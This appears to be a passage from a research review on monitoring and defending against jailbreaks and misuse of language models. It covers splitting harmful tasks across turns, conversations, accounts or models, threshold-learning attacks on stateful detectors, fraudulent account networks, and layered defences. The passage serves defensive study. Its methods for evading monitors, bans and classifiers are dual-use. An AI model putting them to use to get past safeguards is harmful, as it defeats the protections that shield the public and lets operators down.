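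Extra turns can also help the attacker by giving it more tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a test with 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker could read earlier replies and change its approach, but the defenders treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

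The defender had no memory of earlier attempts, so the attacker could not have built up context there. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent tries is 14%, so repetition alone could produce a rise of about this size. The scenarios concerned AI agents and included prompt injection, so the rates may not carry over to chatbots. The design does show the disadvantage of having no memory, since fourteen failed attacks in a row are good evidence that the next message is also an attack.

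### How a moderator can keep track

The most direct method is to score the full transcript again after every message. A cheaper one keeps a running risk score, which rises with each suspicious message and fades over time. One simple version is:

*R*ₜ = 0.8 × *R*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the score of the latest message alone and *R*ₜ is the running score. The table applies both methods to the child who asks for "Ulaanbaatar" a few letters at a time. The scores are invented, and the app blocks anything above 0.5.

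| Message | Letters requested | Message alone | Running score | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ul | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | aa | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 3 | nb | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 4 | aa | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 5 | tar | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Checking each message on its own would allow all five hints. The other two methods would stop the child at the fourth message, when "Ulaanb" would already be on the screen.

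Suppose another child asks for one hint about each of five different cities. If each request again scores 0.20, the running score is the same and the app blocks an innocent user. A model that reads the full transcript could tell the two children apart, but it has to reread the transcript after each new message. In a conversation of 50 equally long messages, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages instead of 50, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

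A third method gives the monitor a summary or a set of quotations. This keeps the text short, but a summary that leaves out the first two hints would make the rest look innocent. Finally, the moderator can link conversations through the user's account or by finding similar activity in different accounts.

### Tests within one conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han et al., 2025) tested monitors that follow a conversation as it develops. It provided a human-checked collection of harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. It also found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026).

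Pramod and colleagues turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless examples from that collection into full conversations. Google's open model Gemma 4 played the assistant and simulated the tools it used. They also made a harder version of the harmful conversations by mixing in harmless requests. The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The last column gives the share of harmful conversations that the monitor first flagged between the assistant's first harmful step and its completion of the task. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each column.

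| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The full transcript, for the overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The full transcript, for the assistant's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations taken from the transcript | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the earlier conversation cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to between 4% and 7%. The monitor that read only the latest message still did fairly well, partly because the assistant often took an openly harmful step before the end of the conversation. The method using quotations needed two model calls for each assistant message, one to select the quotations and one to judge them.

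Most of the badly timed flags came too early. This is safer than flagging too late, but it means stopping users before the assistant has done anything harmful. The monitors also handled refusals poorly. When the researchers changed the conversations so that the assistant refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them on most of the models tested.

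A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers automatically, because a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic's final filter system, by comparison, refused about 0.05% of real traffic. The test conversations were also synthetic and fixed in advance, so they give little evidence about attackers who adapt to the monitor.

More context can even make a classifier worse. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier conversation, setting the threshold so that it stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Adding the history let more attacks through in nine of twelve comparisons, and in one of them attack success rose from 28.4% to 59.1%. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that adding the user's earlier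 messages improved its own detector, cutting false positives from 51% to 22% and misses from 6.3% to 4.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that an existing guard model will work better when given the whole conversation.

Detectors built for long conversations have done better on fixed test sets. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports catching 97.6% of attacks on one set with 6.7% false positives, and 90.7% on another with 3.6%. SelfDefend, a guard classifier in the same comparison, caught 68.2% and 59.1% with more false positives. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by compressing each turn into a short numerical representation and processing the detail only when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, this detector had half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7 and a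 better overall score. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security vendor.

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to set any detector's threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer collects attack conversations, marks the turn at which each first produces harmful help, and picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 55 of them. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of stopping the next attack in time, regardless of the underlying classifier's accuracy.

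The guarantee does not limit false positives, so a monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that the next attack comes from the same mix as the first 60. In tests with strategies missing from those examples, the target rate held in most but not all cases.

Their results also depended on who wrote the attacks. When it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, the best version of their system let through 3.8% and 10.1% of attacks in two sets written by language models, and 19.8% in a set built from the human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues had collected. Tests that use only automated attackers may therefore overstate how well conversation monitors work.

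### A new conversation for every part

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't see what the user asked for in earlier ones. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, and had a language model split each into an average of six parts. They cleared the agent's conversation history after every part, so only changes to files, databases and other services carried over.

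Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks given whole. When the same tasks arrived in parts, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases. The share they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes by the agents.

Three guard models rated about 97% of the parts of the split requests harmless, and a person who checked a sample mostly agreed, so the ratings were probably right. A stricter threshold would therefore mainly block other people's ordinary work.

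*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) more directly compared splitting a harmful task across turns with splitting it across conversations. It tested nine models on two tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon. An attack succeeded if the model supplied at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came in successive messages of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Splitting the tasks did not make two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, meaningfully easier to attack.

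In this experiment, extra turns helped the attacker, but keeping the model from seeing earlier parts of the task helped more. Isak and Dressman suggest that a model can recognise a task's purpose more easily when it can see all the parts.

### Connecting one user's conversations

Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts list the components that a harmful task requires. After each session, a language model checks the assistant's output for these components. Magnet adds any that are found to the user's inventory and flags the user when the inventory contains a preset fraction of the components for one task.

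For the quiz app, the list would contain the five groups of letters in "Ulaanbaatar". A child who collected one group a day from Monday would have four of the five by Thursday, even with dozens of unrelated questions in between. Asking for the same letters twice would not raise the total.

The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught only 44.6% of attacks, although 96.2% of its flags were correct. One that kept a user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. About 95% of the flags from each of these two were correct. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead is about five cases, which is weak evidence that it is better. The evidence that remembering earlier sessions helps is much stronger.

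Magnet did lose less accuracy when the attacker filled the record with repeated messages. When the researchers repeated the messages from one attack session 25 times, the share of attacks caught by the 20-message detector fell from 59% to 43%, because the duplicates displaced other evidence. Magnet's share fell from 73% to 66%. But Magnet can only find tasks that experts have already broken down into parts, and the test assumed that the attacker kept using one account.

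### Connecting different accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor to detect attackers who use many accounts. It first scores how suspicious each request is, then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It groups similar requests from different users. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model is used to check the most suspicious examples together for signs that they belong to one attack.

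To test the monitor, researchers hid cybersecurity attacks split between accounts in a simulated stream of harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker might have completed other parts of the attack before the block.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
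|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linked accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linked accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The linked monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, because it rarely called the language model that compares accounts. Its gains were useful but moderate, and both monitors caught fewer attacks in the larger stream. A real service would have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic.

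Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and groupings, which an outsider could not. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack among several groups and delay its detection. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor check several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. A determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

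Evidence from other conversations helped the monitor more than longer transcripts did. It flagged more harmful requests as related activity built up in other conversations. Within a single conversation, the rate at which it flagged them rose over the first few thousand tokens of earlier text and then levelled off.

OpenAI has begun to use this kind of evidence commercially. For GPT-6 Astra, it improved its safeguards' ability to handle context from other conversations and widened the context that its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. Its announcement gives no separate figures for either change, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one helps.

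### Parts sent to different models

Connecting accounts does not help a company with the parts of a task that an attacker sends elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker with two models, a weaker one that refuses nothing and a stronger one with safety training. The attacker can give the openly harmful parts to the weaker model and only the difficult, innocent-looking parts to the stronger one.

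Brown and colleagues' attack worked similarly. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the operation and gave small tasks to copies of GPT-5.2. The open model alone solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, but the two models together solved between 36.7% and 40.0%. The monitor could read only what the copies of GPT-5.2 received, while the plan that gave those tasks their purpose was in a model that an attacker could run privately. This limit is central to the theoretical argument, examined in a later section, that developers cannot eliminate jailbreaks.

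### Innocent users with similar records

Attacks are rare, and most of an attacker's own traffic may be harmless. The test set in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has about 1,100 sessions. About 1,000 of them contain no attack, and only 109 user messages in the whole set belong to attacks. In Brown and colleagues' larger stream, refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would turn away about 400 of them for every 272 harmful conversations in the stream.

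Some of those false alarms are hard to avoid, because a security engineer's requests over a normal week may match an attacker's. A class of students doing the same exercise could also look like one attacker using many accounts.

A longer memory makes such coincidences more likely. Magnet's inventory only grows, so a professional who used a model for a year might collect every item on a list without planning an attack. Deleting old entries would reduce these false alarms, but it would let a patient attacker wait until the first parts were deleted.

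## Can rate limits and bans stop an attacker who keeps trying?

Strict bans can turn an attack that costs a few hundred dollars into one that needs thousands of accounts, which is probably enough to stop most individuals. They are much weaker against an organisation that already runs thousands of accounts, and they do little against someone who already has a working jailbreak. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from image classifiers, a jailbreak experiment on accounts exempt from bans, and companies that tried to copy a rival's model.

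### How repeated tries add up

A child who asks the quiz app for Mongolia's capital in a thousand different ways only has to succeed once. Under the earlier formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, a defence that fails once in a thousand tries (*p* = 0.001) gives the attacker a chance of about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. If the developer makes the failure rate ten times lower but leaves the number of tries unlimited, the attacker only needs about ten times as many messages for the same chance of success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that success grows predictably with the number of samples an attacker draws.

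The formula can be badly wrong when tries are not independent. Suppose one in ten harmful requests gets through on 1% of tries and the rest never do. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but after 1,000 tries at each request the attacker has answers to almost exactly a tenth of them, while the formula gives 63%. Resending identical text to a classifier that always gives it the same score also gains the attacker nothing.

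An attacker who learns from each answer can do far better than the formula suggests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) compared random guessing with a search that builds on earlier results. Against a simple classifier made from GPT-4.1-nano, random guessing never succeeded, while the search took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries.

### What each limit takes away

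Such an attacker needs a great many answers. Even a blocked message is useful, because it rules something out.

A rate limit slows an attacker down. If a chatbot allows 50 prompts a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 tries has to keep going for 20 days. But the attacker keeps everything learned on earlier days, and the limit also applies to legitimate users who send many prompts.

A ban after repeated flags limits how many answers each account can get. Suppose the app detects every failed try and closes an account at the tenth. If one try in a thousand succeeds, each account gives the attacker about a 1% chance, so the attacker would need about 100 accounts on average. The attacker can continue from a new account after each ban. But each blocked message brings the account closer to a ban, which gives the attacker a reason to send more cautious messages that reveal less.

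Query-similarity detection looks for series of nearly identical questions, so it can detect an attack even if no single question looks harmful. Someone who is learning from the answers usually changes one small thing at a time, because after a large change it is hard to tell what made the difference. A detector that flags 40 nearly identical questions in a row forces the attacker to vary them more, and the attacker then learns less from each answer.

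Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations or accounts, so an attacker can no longer hide questions by spreading them over 30 accounts. It can use shared payment details and timing as well as wording. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught some ordinary jailbreaks this way, but an innocent group such as a school class can produce a similar pattern.

OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to create "meaningful friction" for someone planning a biological attack, who would need repeated help with problems along the way. It calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" because some flagged activity is legitimate defensive work. Its enforcement thresholds vary between products, and the GPT-5.6 system card does not give them.

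### An attack of 660,000 queries

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that had beaten two of the strongest filters in commercial use. Davies and colleagues needed about 660,000 queries and $330 to get past the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to get past the input classifier guarding GPT-5. The only feedback the attack used was whether the classifier had blocked each query.

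Both searches produced universal jailbreaks, which worked on questions about biological misuse that the researchers had not used in the search. Without the attack, the answers scored 0% on a checklist of technical details. With it, the answers Claude gave scored 25.5% on average, or 68% after simple follow-up prompting. GPT-5's scored 75.6%. The two companies' models faced different questions, so the scores cannot be used to tell which classifier was weaker. The researchers also used a simple handwritten jailbreak to get past each model's own refusals, which they found much easier than getting past the classifiers.

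The campaign against Claude used almost as many queries as the 695,000 that all the human testers together had sent to Anthropic's older two-classifier system in its bounty programme. Each query cost about 0.05 cents, so money was hardly an obstacle. The skill required was a larger one, since the attack took months to develop and, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

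The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, which is the most important condition to consider when judging how well bans work. Davies and colleagues say that under realistic conditions the many flags would have led to bans on a range of systems. The result therefore shows what an attacker can do with unlimited tries, but not how far the same attacker would get as an ordinary customer.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, because the attack is a general search method, not a single flaw that a company can patch. It recommends adding batch-level monitoring, as does the ICML version of the paper. Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures before the institute published it.

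### How many accounts would it take?

The answer depends on the share of queries the classifier flagged, which Davies and colleagues do not report. The table therefore uses invented rules and two invented shares, half and one in ten. It assumes that the attacker wants to finish within 30 days and that each account can send up to 1,000 requests a day.

| Rule | Claude campaign, half flagged | Claude campaign, one in ten flagged | GPT-5 campaign, half flagged | GPT-5 campaign, one in ten flagged |
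|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap only | 22 | 22 | 27 | 27 |
| Cap, and a ban at the 100th flag | 3,300 | 660 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Cap, and a ban at the 10th flag | 33,000 | 6,600 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Cap, and a ban at the first flag | 330,000 | 66,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 |

The daily cap by itself slows an attacker very little. Reducing it to 100 requests would raise the number of accounts needed from 22 to 220, but would also get in the way of many software developers. A ban rule slows an attacker much more. If the classifier flags half the queries and the company closes accounts at the tenth flag, each account lasts for about 20 queries, far below the daily cap.

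Bans also make the attack more expensive. If a usable account costs $1, another invented figure, then 33,000 accounts would cost $33,000. That is 100 times the $330 that the institute spent on queries, and more than the $30,000 budget of the "novice" in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

These figures assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the ban rule and that every account is separate. A more cautious attacker might trigger fewer flags per query but would probably need more queries. A company that linked the accounts could close many of them at once, so the attacker would need more accounts.

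A very strict ban rule would soon remove innocent users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, as Anthropic's newest did, someone who sends 100 requests a day will get a false flag about every 20 days. A ban at the first flag would remove that person within weeks, and a ban at the tenth would do so in about 200 days. The company could let old flags expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

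### Networks of fraudulent accounts

A hobbyist is unlikely to run thousands of accounts, but some organisations have. The best-documented cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges.

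The averages are roughly 670 and 1,150 exchanges per account. At those rates, about 570 to 990 accounts could have sent the 660,000 queries in the institute's campaign against Claude. But most of the distillers' messages looked harmless, while a search for a jailbreak repeatedly triggers the classifier.

Such networks are built to survive bans. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to Claude, open a new account whenever the company closes an old one, and mix the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If Anthropic closed each account at its tenth flag, that network could receive 200,000 flags before it needed a new account. That would be enough for the whole campaign against Claude if the classifier flagged no more than 30% of the queries.

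The same cases show that batch-level monitoring can find misuse that is not apparent from a single prompt. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that merely asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic with coordinated timing. Those it linked to Moonshot were harder to recognise as a group because they used several routes to the model.

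Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have since cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 (Xu) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, and set tighter usage limits for accounts that kept trying to extract the model's reasoning. It adds that in September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, but only where the safeguard that blocked them had a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

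This is encouraging evidence that a company can frustrate a persistent opponent with thousands of accounts. But Anthropic also introduced a new classifier and restricted how customers could use the model's reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from bans. Distillation is also more vulnerable to this kind of enforcement than jailbreaking. A distiller needs a huge number of useful answers, so losing 95% of them does serious damage, while someone looking for a universal jailbreak needs only one search to succeed.

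### Do bans stop jailbreakers?

Companies ban many accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million listed for the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the newer bans, and the company reversed 42,000, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

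The totals cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They do not show how many banned users were attempting jailbreaks, how many had already succeeded, or how many came back with another account.

A direct test would run the same jailbreak campaign against the same model with and without bans. UK AISI's experiment ran only without them, and Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 ran without account investigations. The suspensions mentioned in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that bans obstruct people who make no effort to avoid them. None of this evidence measures how much a ban or a rate limit reduces jailbreak success.

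### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers have tested query-similarity detection much more directly on image classifiers. An attacker might slightly change a picture of a dog until the classifier labels it a cat. Without a copy of the model, the attacker may have to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures and check the label each time.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that keeps a record of each account's recent pictures. It turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then measures how close a new picture *x* is to the 50 most similar ones in the record:

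*d*(*x*) = (1/50) × Σᵢ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖

Here *E*(*x*) is the list of numbers for the new picture, and *E*(*x*ᵢ) is the list for one of the 50 earlier pictures. If the average distance *d*(*x*) falls below a threshold, the system treats the account as an attacker's and can close it. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

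They tried two standard attacks and let them continue after each detection. Both always succeeded in the end, but at a high price.

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |

The detector needs 50 earlier pictures before it can flag anything, and it caught both attacks almost as soon as it had them. If every detection closed an account, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to get a single picture mislabelled. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries, for example by rotating the pictures or changing their brightness, the attacks still caused at least 100 detections on average. Stronger disguises led to more detections because they made each answer less informative, so the attack needed more queries. The researchers also suggest waiting for a random number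 of further queries before banning someone, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later defeated four such detectors, including Chen and colleagues', while each was running. They used the detectors' rejections and bans to learn how different two queries had to be to avoid detection, then kept their remaining queries at least that far apart. Earlier attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best detector, but the new ones succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four.

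Two of the detectors keep a separate record for each account, so an attacker can weaken them by opening more accounts. The other two check each query against a shared record of all users' queries, but the adaptive attacks beat them too.

A developer could make the detector more sensitive, but would then flag more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these systems and shows how detection trades off against false positives. A newer method, from *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), also tracks how the classifier's confidence changes from one query to the next. In tests that mixed attacks with harmless queries, it detected 100% of attack sequences, compared with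 97% for an earlier detector, and reduced false positives from 42% to 6%, which would still be far too high for automatic bans.

These results may not fully apply to language models. An attacker who alters a picture has to stay close to the original, while someone asking a harmful question can word it in many different ways. Harmless text is also more repetitive than harmless photographs. A law firm might send the same instructions with 10,000 different contracts, and a similarity detector could wrongly flag those requests as an attacker's repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues' results are still a good reason to test any batch-level monitor against attackers who adapt to it, as well as against recordings of old campaigns.

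### Slow probing and stored records

A detector can compare a new request only with those it has kept. Blacklight, one of the two detectors with a shared record, clears that record about once a day. According to Feng and colleagues, its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. Such a delay can be a real defence because a company may well replace its classifier in that time, which would make some of what the attacker has learned out of date.

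Keeping records for longer can force an attacker to use more accounts. Suppose a company bans any account that sends 50 similar requests within the period covered by its records. An attacker can then send 49 per period from each account without being banned. Sending 660,000 requests in a month would take about 450 accounts if the company keeps records for one day, and about 13,500 if it keeps them for 30 days.

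Keeping longer records also affects the privacy of innocent users, because the company has to store their requests to find the attacker's. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries for longer than strictly necessary creates a privacy risk. Their detector stores 256 numbers per picture instead of the 3,072 that make up the small colour images in their tests, which saves space and avoids keeping the picture itself. Conversations with a chatbot may include medical or legal problems, so a company that keeps them for months to catch slow attackers takes on a more serious responsibility.

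### Attacks prepared somewhere else

All four measures work only if the attacker probes the protected system. An attacker can instead develop a jailbreak on an open model, where nobody counts the attempts, and then use it on the commercial one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this preparation. So far, this approach seems to be less effective against the best filters. Davies and colleagues, who beat two classifiers, knew of no universal jailbreak against either one that had been prepared entirely on another model.

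A finished jailbreak is harder to deal with. The ones the institute found worked on new questions, so someone who obtained a copy would not need to repeat the 660,000 queries or set off the flags they triggered. The institute withheld its attack strings for this reason, but a criminal group could sell or publish its own. Bans make a jailbreak harder to find, but later users need only a copy, and the company then has to recognise the jailbreak from the way people use it.

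## Do several imperfect defences add up to a strong one?

Several imperfect defences can add up to a strong one if they fail on different attacks. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether they do. Most of the combinations they tested failed together more often than a simple calculation would predict, and in one experiment six layers did only slightly better than the best one alone.

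### Why layers should multiply

Suppose a developer protects a model with refusal training, an input check and an output filter, and each misses 10% of attacks on its own. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer. If the second and third layers each miss 10% of the attacks that reach them, 10 get past the second and one gets past the third, for a combined miss rate of 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that the layers' errors are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If 50 of the 1,000 attacks use a disguise that none of the three layers detects, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, 50 times the earlier figure. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each could still miss 100 attacks, the 50 shared ones and 50 others.

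Defences have correlated errors when they tend to miss the same attacks. In the quiz app, the numbered-cities trick could cause such errors, because neither the request nor the answer looks forbidden on its own.

A fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave the 5% unchanged, however well it handled everything else. Even a layer that missed half of all attacks would cut it to about 2.5%, if its misses were independent of the other three layers' misses. A developer therefore needs to know which attacks a new layer catches as well as how many. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

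For two layers that check the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' separate miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each layer misses 10%, together they miss 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. A strongly correlated second layer can still be worth adding, but it helps much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

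### Similar layers make similar mistakes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 rules that searched the action's text for particular patterns.

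| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Written rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules were less accurate than either judge, but pairing a judge with the rules worked better than pairing the two judges. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by 20%, but the rules and three judges together caught nothing extra, because the judges already blocked every action that the new rules caught.

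These results concern agents' actions, not jailbreaks, and nobody was adapting the actions to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could word an action so that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set taken from fields they did not cover. The rules and judges could therefore stop being nearly independent under attack.

Language models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Filters bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a direct connection between the models. Layers that use different kinds of evidence, such as the probe and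 text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined, may be more likely to fail separately.

### A test of seven layers

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported a direct test of layered jailbreak defences. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model that refuses relatively few requests, with seven defences and attacked each one separately. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times.

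The first attacker was a program that searched through combinations of ready-made sentences. The second was a language model that read the protected model's replies and revised its prompts. Both adapted to the defence they faced, but the second usually did worse, probably because it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

| Defence | Success of the sentence search | Success of the rewriting model |
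|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Probe on an early part of the model | 75% | 21% |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe on a middle part of the model | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Without a defence, the sentence search succeeded 74% of the time (95% interval 69% to 79%). Of the six defences other than the guard model, five left the success rate within that interval, and the sixth, the majority vote, reduced it slightly. Only the guard model reduced it greatly.

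To measure overlap, the researchers recorded which requests got through each defence and calculated the correlation for every pair. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. About 71% of the correlation between defences arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Two separate runs against the model with no defence had a similar correlation, averaging 0.62. The experiment could not show that any particular pair of defences shared a weakness beyond this difference in difficulty.

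The researchers also ran the same 800 attack prompts through every defence. Four of the seven returned the unprotected model's answer to nearly all of them. The probe on the middle part of the model had blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but only 30 of these 800 prompts. Two defences that block nothing will always fail together, so a high correlation between them is a sign that both are weak and doesn't show whether they work in similar ways.

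### What the layers achieved together

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the sentence search against whole stacks. Without the guard model, the six remaining layers let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Multiplying the six layers' separate rates gives 14%, which is far too low because every rate reflects the same model's tendency to answer the easier requests.

A more careful estimate is 47%, the share of requests that got past all six defences when each was tested separately. The real stack let through more than that, and the researchers found the same kind of gap in four two-layer stacks, none of which did better than its stronger layer alone. They attribute such gaps to interactions between layers. For example, one layer may alter the prompt or answer that another has to judge, an effect that separate tests cannot show.

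All seven layers together, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That is a difference of two attacks in 300, so the other six layers added no measurable protection. But they did increase refusals of harmless requests, from 26 in 100 with the guard model alone to 83 in 100 with all seven layers, and 23 of those 83 were requests that no single layer had refused.

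The rewriting model, however, got past the guard model 19% of the time, hardly less than its 22% success rate with no defence. The instructions that encourage refusal, which did not help against the sentence search, cut the rewriting model's success rate to 7%. A stack with both defences would include an effective one against each attacker, so the two attacks together make a better case for layers than the first alone. But the defences were tested separately, so these results do not show whether a stack would keep both benefits.

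Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that developers should test attacks against the full stack of defences and treat any estimate from testing the layers separately as a best case. They still consider a second layer useful whenever it blocks something the first lets through. Their experiment covered only single-message attacks on two small, older models. On one of these, Llama 2, the seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks but was unusable because it also refused all 100 harmless requests.

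### Attacking one layer at a time

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pipeline stopped every ordinary attack using a set of dangerous requests, but 71% of attacks succeeded when the researchers targeted its layers in stages.

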